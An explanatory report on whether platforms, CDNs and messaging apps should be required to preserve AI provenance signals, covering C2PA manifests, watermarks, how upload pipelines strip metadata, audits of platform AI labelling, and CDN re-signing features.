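# Should Online Intermediaries Be Required to Preserve AI Provenance Signals?

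## What are provenance signals, and who handles them on the way to a viewer?

A provenance signal is information attached to a media file, or hidden in it, that records how someone made or changed the file and whether they used AI. Photographers and picture agencies have long kept captions, dates and camera settings inside image files. Several large AI developers now add their own signals to the pictures, sound and text their systems produce, and some cameras and phones sign photographs as they take them. *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next* (Katz, 2026) reports that laws in the European Union and California began requiring AI companies to mark AI-generated content on August 2, 2026.

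Many of these signals never reach viewers. A file usually passes through several intermediaries, meaning services that store, process or pass on media that other people made. These services tend to make new copies of the file, and the copies often lack the signal. Lawmakers are deciding whether to forbid this loss of signals, and California will do so for large platforms from January 1, 2027.

### The route of one image

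When a user asks ChatGPT for a picture of a collapsed bridge, OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, adds two signals to the image. It stores a signed record in the file and uses SynthID, a Google DeepMind tool, to put an invisible watermark in the pixels. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that the record holds more detail and the watermark is a backup in case the record is lost.

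The user then saves the picture to a phone, so the phone's maker and the photo app's developer are also involved. An exact copy of the file keeps both signals. A screenshot creates a new file with much the same pixels but no record, though the watermark may well survive.

A social platform next receives the upload and typically makes its own versions in several sizes. Platforms handle the record differently. TikTok checks for it at upload and labels the post as AI-generated. LinkedIn shows a small "cr" icon that opens the details, but the image it displays no longer contains the record, so a viewer cannot check that copy with an independent tool. Both examples come from *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* by IPTC (2026), the press industry's standards body for metadata.

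The platform, or a news site that runs the same picture, may deliver it through a content delivery network (CDN), a network of servers that keeps copies near users and often resizes or recompresses them. A CDN works for the website and has no direct relationship with the viewer. The CDN company picks the default settings, but its customer can change them. According to IPTC, customers can configure most CDN tools to keep metadata. News sites may also lose metadata earlier, in the content management systems that produce a version of each picture for every screen size.

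A reader then saves the picture and sends it to a friend through a messaging app, which may shrink it again. Unlike social platforms, messaging apps pass media between chosen people and have no public page for a label. If the app encrypts messages end to end, the company cannot inspect the picture on its servers, so any processing of the signal has to happen on the sender's and recipient's phones.

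The friend usually sees only the picture. To learn more, the friend needs a browser extension, a site that shows the icon, or a checking tool to upload the file to. OpenAI's own tool gives an inconclusive result when it finds no signal, because someone may have stripped it. An AI image that has lost its signals therefore looks the same as a photograph that never had any. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), a guide that the US National Security Agency wrote with Australian, Canadian and British agencies, warns readers not to automatically distrust media that lacks provenance, since people withhold it for good reasons such as privacy. IPTC hopes that missing provenance will one day be a warning sign. If that happens, a service that strips provenance from files will also make genuine photographs look suspicious.

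The dispute over intermediaries arises because the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative systems to mark their output, but whether the mark survives depends mostly on others who handle the file. OpenAI argues that provenance "only works if it survives beyond the first platform". OpenAI bears the cost of marking and so has an interest in making others protect the result, but a marking rule does achieve little if the next service discards the mark. Yet even IPTC, which promotes the technology, describes the signed record as "removable by design". It reasons that many tools remove metadata for legitimate reasons, and that forcing the record to persist could harm compatibility and users' control over their own files. A platform can also object that it neither made the picture nor chose the signal. The case for a requirement depends largely on whether the losses come from careless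 engineering that a rule could easily correct, or are a side effect of things that users and services want.

### Four kinds of signal

| Signal | Where it sits | What it can record | What usually destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedded metadata (EXIF, IPTC and XMP fields) | Unsigned fields inside the file, outside the picture or sound | Camera, date, place, caption, credit, AI origin | Uploading, re-saving, format conversion, screenshots |
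| Signed C2PA manifest | Usually inside the file; sometimes in a separate file or online | Tool, time, AI use, edits, earlier versions | The same processes; altering the file also breaks the match between the two |
| Watermark | In the pixels, sound or wording | Usually an identifier, or a trace of one company's tools | Strong compression, cropping, noise, heavy edits, deliberate attack |
| Fingerprint | In a database, away from the file | Nothing by itself; it links a copy to a stored entry | Changes large enough to spoil the match, or loss of the database |

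Ordinary metadata, such as EXIF and IPTC fields, is the oldest kind of provenance signal and the easiest to fake, because anyone can rewrite it without leaving a trace. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) worry about laws that would make platforms display any provenance data in a widely adopted format. Such laws could lead platforms to show manipulated fields to a large audience and appear to endorse them.

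The signed kind follows a technical standard called C2PA, named after the industry body that publishes it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Companies set up the coalition in 2021 to unite two projects, one led by Adobe and the other by Microsoft and the BBC, according to the NSA guide. Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI now sit on its steering committee, so some of the firms whose services handle other people's files also help write the standard. "Content Credentials" is the public name for records that follow the standard.

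A single record, called a manifest, consists of assertions (statements about the file), a claim that gathers them, and a digital signature on the claim. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) lists two assertions that every manifest must contain: a list of actions, and a hard binding, which is a cryptographic hash that ties the manifest to the file. For a new AI image, the list of actions must include a "created" action with the time, the name of the generating tool and a "digital source type". IPTC maintains the vocabulary for digital source types, which has separate terms for media that a trained model made entirely and media that a model altered. Optional assertions can name the model and hold the user's prompt and reference images, according to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026). If someone later edits the image in software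 that supports the standard, the software writes a second manifest that refers to the first version as an "ingredient".

A valid manifest shows that the record is intact, belongs to this file and was signed by a trusted signer, which under the current rules is a tool or device. It does not show that the picture is truthful, and identifying a person or publisher requires an additional, optional assertion. Critics think even this description is generous. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the specifications: that a checking tool can detect tampering with the credentials, and that it can detect changes to certain parts of the file. The check for changes skips positions in an "exclusion range", so some other metadata in the file could change unnoticed. C2PA, by contrast, writes that any change to the file invalidates the manifest. This criticism concerns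 how far to trust a manifest that arrives, which is a separate problem from manifests being lost along the way.

Watermarks hold much less information but survive ordinary processing better. Young and colleagues rate them as resistant to removal by platforms but not to deliberate removal attacks, and rate signed provenance on its own as resistant to neither. Detection is statistical and sometimes produces false positives and false negatives. It also generally depends on the watermark's owner, because publishing the method makes it easy to reverse-engineer. Adobe has published one watermark, TrustMark, as an open specification, but IPTC considers it useful only against accidental loss. When the method is secret, an intermediary may preserve a watermark by processing files gently, but it can't read the watermark or check that it survived.

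A text watermark is embedded in the choice of words. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing among suitable next words, normally using a random number to make each choice. *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, describes replacing that random number with one that depends on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but someone with the key can test whether the sequence of words fits it better than chance would allow. The watermark doesn't rely on hidden characters or metadata, so it survives metadata removal and copying and pasting. Light editing usually leaves it in place, but a complete rewrite destroys it.

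Short passages contain too few word choices for a watermark to be detected reliably, so the EU's Code of Practice asks for one only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to the law firm Freshfields. Because the watermark is in the choice of words, the usual image-processing steps don't affect it. A platform that automatically translates or paraphrases posts might remove it, since Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists translation and paraphrase among the reasons a mark may be missing.

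Fingerprinting adds nothing to the file that could be stripped out. A program computes a compact description of the picture and looks for a match in a database. The description stays roughly the same after small changes to the picture. Online services already use this technique to catch known illegal images, but Young and colleagues reject it for high-confidence results because different pictures can produce matching descriptions. They recommend that people review possible matches, which also raises storage costs.

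A watermark or fingerprint can serve as a soft binding, which lets software find a manifest that has been separated from its file. C2PA's document for its Soft Binding API describes a hypothetical designer who makes an AI picture of a monument in a flood. A malicious user takes a screenshot and posts it on platforms that strip manifests. A viewer's browser reads the surviving watermark, fetches the manifest from an online repository and flags the picture as AI-generated. The scenario illustrates the design but does not test it, and it assumes that the designer added a watermark, that somebody stored the manifest, and that the viewer's browser looks for them.

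### Five duties that "preserve" could mean

People who call on intermediaries to preserve provenance may have quite different obligations in mind. From the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. Do not deliberately remove a signal. This forbids a service from stripping provenance on purpose. It may not reach software that drops metadata by default, and Katz, who works for a provenance vendor, calls automatic loss during upload and conversion the most common failure of Content Credentials. A blunt ban could also catch benign removal. IPTC advises news publishers, for now, to strip all existing C2PA data before publication and sign a fresh manifest, partly to protect sources.

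2. Copy the signal to processed versions. When a service makes a thumbnail, the metadata goes with it. This suits ordinary fields such as a credit line. It suits a signed manifest badly, because the hard binding matches the old file and a checking tool will report a mismatch.

3. Carry the signal forward with a new signature. The service writes a new manifest for the resized copy, names the original as its parent and signs the result. It needs a certificate and signing keys to do so, and it takes responsibility for its description of what it did to the file.

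4. Recover a signal that has been lost. The service searches an incoming file for a watermark, or computes a fingerprint, and asks a repository for the missing manifest. Here it repairs damage that other parties caused. The work could be considerable: IPTC notes that the standard currently requires checking tools to query every watermarking system on C2PA's list.

5. Show the signal to users. The service turns the data into a label, an icon or a panel of details, and has to decide what to display when signals are weak or contradict each other. Young and colleagues would have platforms show validated C2PA manifests by default, and let users download the complete manifest or explore it with other tools.

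The duties are ordered roughly by how much a service must do to meet them, but a service can meet a later duty and fail an earlier one. LinkedIn partly meets the fifth when it shows its icon on a picture whose manifest is gone. A CDN could fully meet the third but not the fifth, because it has no screen of its own. Some practices also don't fit neatly under any one duty. In an older version of its implementation guidance, C2PA recommends against removing a manifest completely unless a link to an external copy replaces it. The link makes the file smaller and keeps the record available for as long as someone maintains the external copy. A law requiring services to "preserve" provenance would have to specify whether such a link is enough.

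## Why do intermediaries remove provenance signals, and how often?

Most embedded metadata disappears because services make new copies of the files people upload, and the software that writes those copies leaves the metadata out. Some services also remove it on purpose, which looks the same from outside.

### What happens to a file after upload

A JPEG image file consists of a series of segments. Some hold the compressed picture, while others hold the EXIF, IPTC and XMP fields or the C2PA manifest. When someone uploads a photograph to a social platform, the process varies from service to service, but it typically goes like this:

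1. The software decodes the file, turning the compressed data into a grid of coloured pixels in memory. The metadata is not part of that grid, so the program has to read it separately if a later step is going to use it.
2. It rotates the picture if necessary. Many phones save photographs the way the sensor captured them and use an EXIF field to record which way is up. Once the software has turned the pixels, that field is wrong, and copying it could make a viewing program turn the picture a second time.
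3. It resizes the grid. Any fields that give the old width and height are now wrong too.
4. An encoder compresses the resized grid and writes a new file. It needs only the pixels and a few settings, and it adds the old metadata only if the program supplies it. Most default loss happens here.
5. The software repeats the process to make a thumbnail, a phone version and a large-screen version. One omission in the code therefore affects every version.
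6. The service stores the new files. It may keep the original as well, but viewers usually don't receive it.
7. A CDN delivers one of the versions and may recompress it or convert it to another format, so metadata that the platform kept can still disappear.

Video goes through a similar process, with versions at several qualities for different connection speeds. Watermarks usually survive all of this.

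Metadata can be lost this way without anyone deciding to delete it. The best evidence that this happens in practice is an old test of 15 social media sites by IPTC (2016). Some sites preserved metadata in images downloaded at their original size but lost it in images they had rescaled, which is consistent with accidental loss during re-encoding. Michael Steidl, then IPTC's managing director, suggested that the sites' quality-control staff might not know their software was removing metadata.

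Copying a signed manifest into a re-encoded file does not keep the manifest valid. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports that the July 2026 run of Metawatch, IPTC's monthly scan of news sites, found one image with an intact signature whose bytes had changed after signing. This typically means that a CDN re-encoded the file.

### Deliberate removal

Privacy is the most familiar reason for stripping metadata on purpose, since a photograph's EXIF fields can record where it was taken. News organisations may also need to protect their sources. IPTC (2019) listed both among the reasons news images lack metadata, along with publishing tools that remove it "inadvertently or deliberately" and photographers or agencies that never supplied it.

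Intermediaries also remove metadata to reduce file size. *An Overview of Image Metadata*, published by the content delivery company KeyCDN, cites research by the firm Dexecure that metadata can make up more than 15% of a JPEG. The proportional saving is greater for small images, since 10 kilobytes of metadata adds 1% to a one-megabyte photograph but doubles a 10-kilobyte thumbnail. IPTC accepts that sites may want to strip metadata from small images to save bandwidth, but asks them to keep it on larger ones.

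Removing metadata can also improve security. Attackers can hide malicious code in metadata fields, or craft fields that exploit bugs in the software that reads them. Building a new file from only the pixels removes this material. The risk is a reason to be wary of copying every unknown field, but it doesn't obviously justify discarding a few well-defined ones.

Facebook's past behaviour suggests that a service can choose which metadata to keep. In 2016 it removed all EXIF data from images. IPTC's *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019) reports that by then Facebook kept a few rights fields in two of the older formats and wrote its own data into two fields, but removed everything else, including all XMP data. Facebook's software could evidently add metadata to the files it served, so the remaining losses were not simply due to a technical limit.

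### Reading a signal, then discarding it

A platform can use a provenance signal and still strip it. The platform's software reads the manifest or IPTC field in an uploaded picture, finds the statement that AI made it, and saves that fact in a database with the post. The app then shows a label whenever it displays the post, but the encoder still makes the usual copies without metadata. A viewer who saves the picture gets a copy with neither the label nor the metadata. If the viewer posts that copy elsewhere, the only signal the next platform can read is a watermark, if the picture has one.

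Some platforms read provenance signals but don't show them to users. Andy Parsons, who leads content authenticity at Adobe and helped drive the C2PA standard, told Indicator, which investigates digital deception, that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally.

Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of whether signals survive posting, in *Drowning in AI Slop*. On September 21, 2026, they posted AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. After 24 hours, they downloaded the copies each service allowed: Reels (short videos) from Instagram, everything from TikTok, images from X, and their own videos from YouTube's creator pages. Most of the original signals were gone, but OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still detect their companies' marks in the copies, presumably from watermarks.

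TikTok stripped most of the original signals, as the other platforms did, but unlike them it consistently added its own AI signal to downloaded copies, both as ordinary metadata and as C2PA data. Some YouTube downloads also contained C2PA data. TikTok's practice makes it hard to argue that a large platform can't attach provenance to the files it produces. But the new signal doesn't restore the original record, which might have named the generating tool and listed earlier edits.

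### Tests of photographers' metadata

Photographers complained about sites stripping metadata long before generative AI. IPTC tested social media sites in 2013, 2016 and 2019 by uploading an image with known values in many metadata fields, then checking what each site displayed and what remained in saved or downloaded copies. The photography site MCP Actions reported that the social network Google+ kept all the metadata in the 2013 test. In 2016, ten of the 15 sites removed at least some metadata from downloads, and only Behance, Adobe's portfolio site, did well at both keeping and displaying it.

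By 2019 the results depended largely on the type of service. Dropbox, Google Drive and Microsoft OneDrive returned the original file unchanged, although the preview images on Dropbox and OneDrive had no metadata. Flickr and Google Photos also let users download the original. The stock photo sites Unsplash, Pexels and Pixabay stripped all metadata. This is probably because storage services exist to return the same file, while sites that show pictures to the public need versions that load quickly.

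A survey reported in Fstoppers' *Adding Metadata to Your Images Is a Waste of Time* found that 82% of photographers added copyright information to their files. Twitter, Pinterest and LinkedIn removed every metadata field. Half of news websites deleted part of the information, and another 40% deleted all of it.

IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) gives more recent figures for news sites. Its crawler takes up to 20 recent articles from each site and examines the main photograph in each. In the run of November 1, 2026, it covered 7,350 images from 477 publishers. Only 9.9% of the images had any IPTC metadata, and 0.54%, or about 40, had a C2PA manifest. The crawler found no IPTC metadata on 377 of the 477 sites.

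The situation may have worsened. In 2018 the image-protection company IMATAG found no embedded metadata in 80% of editorial images; the equivalent Metawatch figure for September 2026, in IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), was 89.3%. The two studies chose different sites, so part of the rise may come from the sample. *USA Today* went from 0% of images with credit information in 2019 to at least 74% in each of Metawatch's three earlier runs and 95% in September 2026, so a publisher that decides to fix its systems evidently can. But across those four runs, nine publishers went from nothing to something and 18 went from something to nothing.

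Most IPTC metadata is probably already missing when an image reaches the CDN, either because the publisher's own software removed it or because nobody added it. IPTC's *CDN analysis* found metadata in 4.8% of images delivered through Fastly, 7.4% through Cloudflare, 11.9% through Akamai and 12.5% through Amazon's CloudFront, but also in only 12.8% of images with no identified CDN. If CDNs caused most of the loss, that last figure should be much higher. IPTC acknowledges that it can't easily tell whether metadata was removed or never added, because it sees only the final image. The tiny number of C2PA manifests is hard to interpret for the same reason, since most news photographs probably never had one.

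### Tests with AI-generated media

Upload tests with AI-generated files avoid this problem, because the tester can check which signals are present before posting. In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, confirmed that it contained Content Credentials, and posted it with default settings on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube gave viewers any notice, an "Altered or synthetic content" label that didn't mention AI and appeared in a description they had to click to open.

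This was one video, so the result says nothing about images or other tools. It also didn't catch every company breaking a promise. TikTok and LinkedIn had said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, but Meta and Pinterest had made that commitment only for images, and Snapchat had no apparent connection with the standard. (The newspaper's own record is no better by IPTC's measure: Metawatch found no embedded metadata on any of the *Post* photographs it sampled in September 2026.)

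In a much larger audit that same autumn, Indicator published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only content made with its in-app tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and told Indicator that labelling would improve.

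Labelling had improved somewhat by March 2026, when Indicator repeated the audit on the same platforms with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved. Results depended on the generating tool, the platform and even the device used for the upload, so any single percentage for a platform hides a lot of variation, and a test from one phone or computer may not hold for another.

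A label can be missing even when the platform received the signal. IPTC (2026) examined the March results and found that platforms often did not read the part of the file that contained the signal. Meta's AI tool put its declaration in an ordinary IPTC field, while OpenAI and Google put theirs inside a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read the IPTC field but not the manifest, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but could handle only OpenAI's simpler manifests, not Google's. IPTC recommends that AI tools use both methods. A rule against removing signals would not fix this kind of failure, because the signal was still in the file when it reached the platform.

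By September 2026 the labels were more common. Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten generative AI tools to make 17 files, each showing a realistic person walking down a street. The researchers could detect machine-readable signals in 15 of the files. They uploaded all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, but YouTube accepted only the eight videos, so there were 59 uploads in total. The platforms labelled 36 of them (61%): 14 of 17 on Instagram, 10 of 17 on TikTok, 7 of 17 on X and 5 of 8 on YouTube.

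Instagram's score jumped from 14% in March to 82% in September. Meta may have started reading more kinds of signal, but the two tests used different tools and files, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. With 17 files, each one changes a platform's score by about six percentage points. The researchers used one account, standard settings and a single prompt. They didn't compare apps with websites, or different image formats, and either could affect the results. For example, the same software can keep metadata when it resizes a JPEG but lose it when it resizes a PNG.

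Upload tests also measure platforms under favorable conditions, because the tester leaves the signals intact. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 real posts from the four platforms in late August 2026 and annotated a random 500 by hand. Among posts they had found with keywords such as "war", "police" and "disaster", they identified 43 deepfakes, meaning realistic generated or manipulated media that could pass as authentic. Of these, 14 (33%) had an AI label. The creators of the other 29 may have used tools that add no signal, removed the signal themselves, or posted a copy whose signal an earlier platform had stripped. Nobody can tell from the finished post which of these happened, so the study can't show how many more labels a preservation duty would produce. The annotators also required clear visual evidence of manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

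This table gives the most recent test for each service. "Labelled" refers to what the platform displayed, and the last column describes the file a user could download from the platform.

| Service | Test | AI uploads labelled | Signals in the copy that came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 14 of 17 | Mostly stripped from Reels, but watermark checks still worked |
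| TikTok | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 10 of 17 | Originals mostly stripped; TikTok added its own; watermark checks still worked |
| X | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 7 of 17 | Mostly stripped from images, but watermark checks still worked |
| YouTube | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 5 of 8 | Mostly stripped; C2PA data in some creator downloads; watermark checks still worked |
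| LinkedIn | Labels: Indicator, March 2026. Copies: The Washington Post, October 2025 | 67% | Content Credentials stripped from one video |
| Pinterest | Labels: Indicator, March 2026. Copies: The Washington Post, October 2025 | 67% | Content Credentials stripped from one video |
| Facebook | The Washington Post, October 2025 | 0 of 1 | Content Credentials stripped from one video |
| Snapchat | The Washington Post, October 2025 | 0 of 1 | Content Credentials stripped from one video |
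| Dropbox, Google Drive, OneDrive | IPTC, spring 2019 | Not tested | Original file unchanged; Dropbox and OneDrive previews stripped |

None of these tests covers private messaging apps such as WhatsApp or Signal, and none can show what a company keeps on its own servers. A platform that serves stripped copies may still hold the original file with its manifest, which would make the record easier to restore than if the platform had deleted the original.

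Some of the labelling figures may already be out of date. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in November X was testing a way to automatically detect and tag AI-generated posts. On December 2, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that Instagram was making creators more responsible for labelling. Both changes concern what users see in the app, not the contents of the files they download.

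## Can a file be resized and recompressed without losing its provenance?

Files in most image formats can be resized and recompressed without losing their provenance. Several companies that deliver images already do this, usually as a setting that the customer has to turn on. The service has to write and sign a new manifest, because the old one no longer matches the changed file, and attach the old one as history. This makes files bigger, and viewers have to trust the service's account of what it did.

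### Why the old manifest stops matching

A hard binding relies on a hash, a short number calculated from the bytes of a file. SHA-256, the method C2PA suggests by default, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Changing one byte gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A checking tool recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the signed manifest.

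Resizing a picture or saving a JPEG again at lower quality changes almost all of the file's bytes. Even converting a PNG to lossless WebP, which leaves every pixel identical, breaks the match, because the hash covers the stored bytes and not the picture. The designers intended this, and C2PA's specification describes a hard binding as matching a single file, "not even other assets derived from it or renditions produced from it".

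The hashing method varies with the file format. For JPEG, PNG and GIF files, C2PA recommends hashing the file's named blocks except the one that holds the manifest, because a manifest can't contain a hash of itself. For MP4 video, the program can hash pieces separately and combine the results in a tree, so that a player can check one part of a long film without downloading all of it. A standard manifest contains exactly one hard binding, so a platform that makes six sizes of a picture normally needs six new manifests.

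A soft binding tolerates resizing and recompression because it depends on how the content looks or sounds. It is less exact than a hard binding, and C2PA forbids using it in place of one.

### How a service carries the record forward

Suppose a news site's CDN receives the AI-generated picture of the collapsed bridge with OpenAI's manifest intact and needs a version 600 pixels wide. The steps below follow version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, but the definitions of actions come from version 2.2. Fastly and other companies have since moved to version 2.4.

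1. **Check the incoming manifest.** The CDN's software confirms that the manifest follows the format, that nobody has changed it since signing, and that the hash matches the file. It also checks whether the signer's certificate was in date, whether the issuer has revoked it, and whether it leads back to an authority on a list the software trusts. C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if it passes everything except the last test, and "trusted" if it passes that too.

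2. **Make the new copy.** The software decodes, resizes and recompresses the picture as usual.

3. **List the original as an ingredient.** The new manifest names the original as its "parent". The software also copies OpenAI's manifest, unchanged, into the new file, so its signature still works. If that manifest is stored online and the software can't fetch it, the specification provides an error code to record the gap.

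4. **Record what happened.** The first action has to be "opened", which shows that the CDN started from an existing file. The next is "resized" or "transcoded". C2PA classes transcoding, which includes scaling to a new resolution, as a non-editorial change. Cropping has a separate action, sensibly enough, since a crop can remove the part of a picture that matters.

5. **Hash the new file.** In a JPEG the manifest comes before the picture data, so its size affects the position of everything after it. The software reserves some space, works out the hash, and then fills in the blanks.

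6. **Sign.** The software signs the new manifest with a private key and includes the matching certificate. It should also get a timestamp from an independent authority, because a manifest without one stops being valid when the certificate expires.

Someone who opens the resized image in a checking tool sees two records, one from the CDN stating that it resized an existing image and one from OpenAI stating that an AI model made that image. The tool can check both signatures and compare the CDN's hash with the file. It can't check OpenAI's hash, because that hash belongs to a larger file that the viewer doesn't have.

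Services that add or remove information without changing the content can use an "update manifest", which takes less work because it needs no new hash. A service can't use one after resizing a file, because the changed content needs a new hash.

C2PA's implementation guidance recommends writing manifests at significant moments, such as creation or export from an editing program, and otherwise as rarely as possible, because signing takes work and long histories are harder to check. But the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Cloudflare becomes the first major content delivery network to implement Content Credentials* explains that each resize or format change is a separate transformation that needs a record and a signature. Both approaches are reasonable, but a law that required services to carry provenance forward at every step would in effect choose the second, and a picture that passes through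 four services would collect four extra manifests.

Signing every version takes less work than it might seem, because a CDN usually makes each version once and serves the stored copy many times. The work grows with the number of versions rather than the number of views.

### The cost in file size

The extra bytes are a bigger problem, but almost entirely for small images. The table uses illustrative round numbers of 40 KB for a manifest, 4 MB for a photograph and 15 KB for its thumbnail. The second row adds Fastly's own signed addition, which the company puts at roughly 12.5 KB, excluding the small preview image it also embeds. The third row assumes half a kilobyte for a link and its XMP wrapper.

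| What the file carries | Added to a 4 MB photograph | Added to a 15 KB thumbnail |
|---|---|---|
| 40 KB manifest | 1% | 267% |
| 40 KB manifest plus Fastly's 12.5 KB | 1.3% | 350% |
| 0.5 KB link to a manifest stored elsewhere | 0.01% | 3% |

The pictures on a news home page with 40 such thumbnails would grow from 600 KB to 2.2 MB if each carried its 40 KB manifest, but only to 620 KB if each carried a link to it instead. Nobody looking at a home page is likely to inspect 40 manifests, so most readers would download the extra 1.6 MB without using it.

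Some of those bytes may be empty padding. C2PA's specification recommends that software reserve 25 KB for the signature when it doesn't yet know the final size, which is more than the whole thumbnail takes up. Fastly's figure suggests that a careful implementation can use much less.

Under the specification, software can compress a whole manifest, and C2PA recommends this for small files with large manifests. The preview images inside a manifest won't shrink much, because they are usually compressed already. Compression also doesn't work with the simplest kind of hard binding, and according to the guidance, it is incompatible with the method for MP4 files.

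### Links to a manifest stored elsewhere

Linking to the manifest saves the most space. The service stores the manifest on a server, called a manifest repository, and writes the manifest's address into an XMP field in the picture. A web server can also send the address alongside the picture file, but that address is lost when a reader saves the picture.

A service that links to a manifest in a repository still has to sign a new manifest for the thumbnail. If it linked to OpenAI's original manifest, a checking tool would compare the thumbnail with a hash of the original file, and the check would fail.

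The link is also fragile because it is ordinary metadata, and the next service to process the picture may strip it along with everything else in XMP. The repository may also close. A war photograph may matter as evidence 20 years later, when the company that hosted its manifest may no longer exist. An embedded manifest doesn't depend on anyone's server in this way.

Fetching a manifest also lets the repository's owner track the viewer, because the request reveals the viewer's IP address, the time and which picture it was. If browsers fetched manifests automatically for every image, repository owners would collect a partial record of what people read. In a related case, version 2.2 of the C2PA specification allows a manifest to keep some of its data online but directs checking tools not to fetch that data during validation, "for privacy and reliability reasons".

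A website can reduce the problem by hosting the manifest on the server that delivers the picture, since that server already receives the viewer's request. Alternatively, the tool can wait to fetch the manifest until the viewer clicks. A rule that accepts links to manifests could fairly require either.

Mixing the methods makes more sense than using one for every file. A service could embed the manifest in the large version that people open, save and share, and use a link for thumbnails. A law that required an embedded manifest in every file would rule this out for little benefit.

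### What companies have deployed

PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* (2025) reported that in February 2025 Cloudflare became the first large CDN to launch a feature that preserves credentials, and quoted the company calling their loss "now a solved problem" for its customers. The headline overstates the feature's reach, because it belongs to one product, Cloudflare Images, and customers have to turn it on.

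Cloudflare's *Preserve Content Credentials* describes a setting that controls whether Cloudflare keeps the credentials on pictures that a customer stores elsewhere. When the setting is on, Cloudflare keeps the existing credentials and adds a signed description of what it changed. In Cloudflare's example, a Nikon camera's record of a photograph stays as it was and Cloudflare's actions follow it. When the setting is off, Cloudflare always discards the credentials. The customer turns the setting on for each "zone", usually a website domain. For pictures stored with Cloudflare, one setting covers the whole account.

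Fastly's Image Optimizer also strips metadata by default, to keep images small. In the second half of 2026, Fastly extended its C2PA support from JPEG to every image format it handles except JPEG XL, updated it to version 2.4, and opened it to all Image Optimizer customers at no extra charge. To request C2PA support, the customer adds a "c2pa" value to the image request. According to Fastly's *metadata*, the software attaches a manifest only if the source image already had one; otherwise it ignores the instruction and sends a warning. Fastly can also keep a few copyright fields, but only when both the source and the result are JPEGs.

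Cloudinary, which stores and transforms media for other companies' websites, goes furthest. Its *Content provenance and authenticity*, updated in November 2026, describes support for common image formats including JPEG, PNG, WebP and AVIF, with MP4 video in beta testing. Cloudinary adds a new signed manifest to the existing ones and marks any earlier manifest with an invalid signature as invalid. It also starts a provenance record when a customer uses one of its generative AI tools on a picture that had none. Customers have to ask the support team to enable these features, and there is no bulk process for files already in storage.

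A service can also produce a valid manifest but lose the file's history. According to AWS's *C2PA manifest structure*, from the documentation for Amazon's Chinese cloud regions, the video conversion tool MediaConvert can sign its MP4 output and record that it opened and transcoded a file, but it doesn't preserve any manifests in the input. An AI-generated video would come out with a new, genuine signature but no statement that AI made it. A rule that only required output files to have a valid manifest would allow this.

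| Service | What happens to the old manifest | Formats | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Images | Kept, with signed actions added | Images | Off until the customer enables it |
| Fastly Image Optimizer | Kept and re-signed | All its image formats except JPEG XL | Customer requests it; default is to strip |
| Cloudinary | Kept, with a new manifest on top | Most common image formats; MP4 in beta | Support team must enable it |
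| AWS MediaConvert | Dropped and replaced | MP4 | Customer supplies the certificate and key |

Smaller companies offer similar features. ImageKit's *Content Credentials (C2PA)* describes signing of transformed images as a paid add-on. Website owners can run mod_pagespeed on their own servers to shrink images. Its *Keep C2PA content credentials through image optimization* says that the software preserves provenance by default, except in PNG files, where the feature is experimental and off. So an image optimiser can ship with preservation on. The large CDNs chose to leave it off by default because their customers pay them to make pages fast.

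Social platforms preserve provenance less well than CDNs do. TikTok tends to replace original signals with its own, much as MediaConvert does, and none of the four platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues tested reliably returned a file whose new provenance record contained the original. The obstacle doesn't seem to be technical, at least for images, since a CDN does the same kind of resizing and keeps the original record.

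### Finding a manifest after it is lost

When an earlier service has already stripped the manifest, a watermark or fingerprint may lead back to it. The current version of C2PA's guidance describes the preferred method:

1. Before publication, the creator's software hides an identifier in the picture as a watermark. It also computes a fingerprint, stores that in the manifest, and puts a copy of the manifest in a repository.
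2. Later, someone finds a copy with no manifest. Their software reads the identifier and asks the repository for the matching record.
3. The software computes a fingerprint of the copy and compares it with the one in the manifest. If they differ, the picture has changed or the watermark came from somewhere else.

The third step guards against an attacker who copies the watermark from a genuine photograph onto a fake. Without this step, the fake would appear to have the photograph's history.

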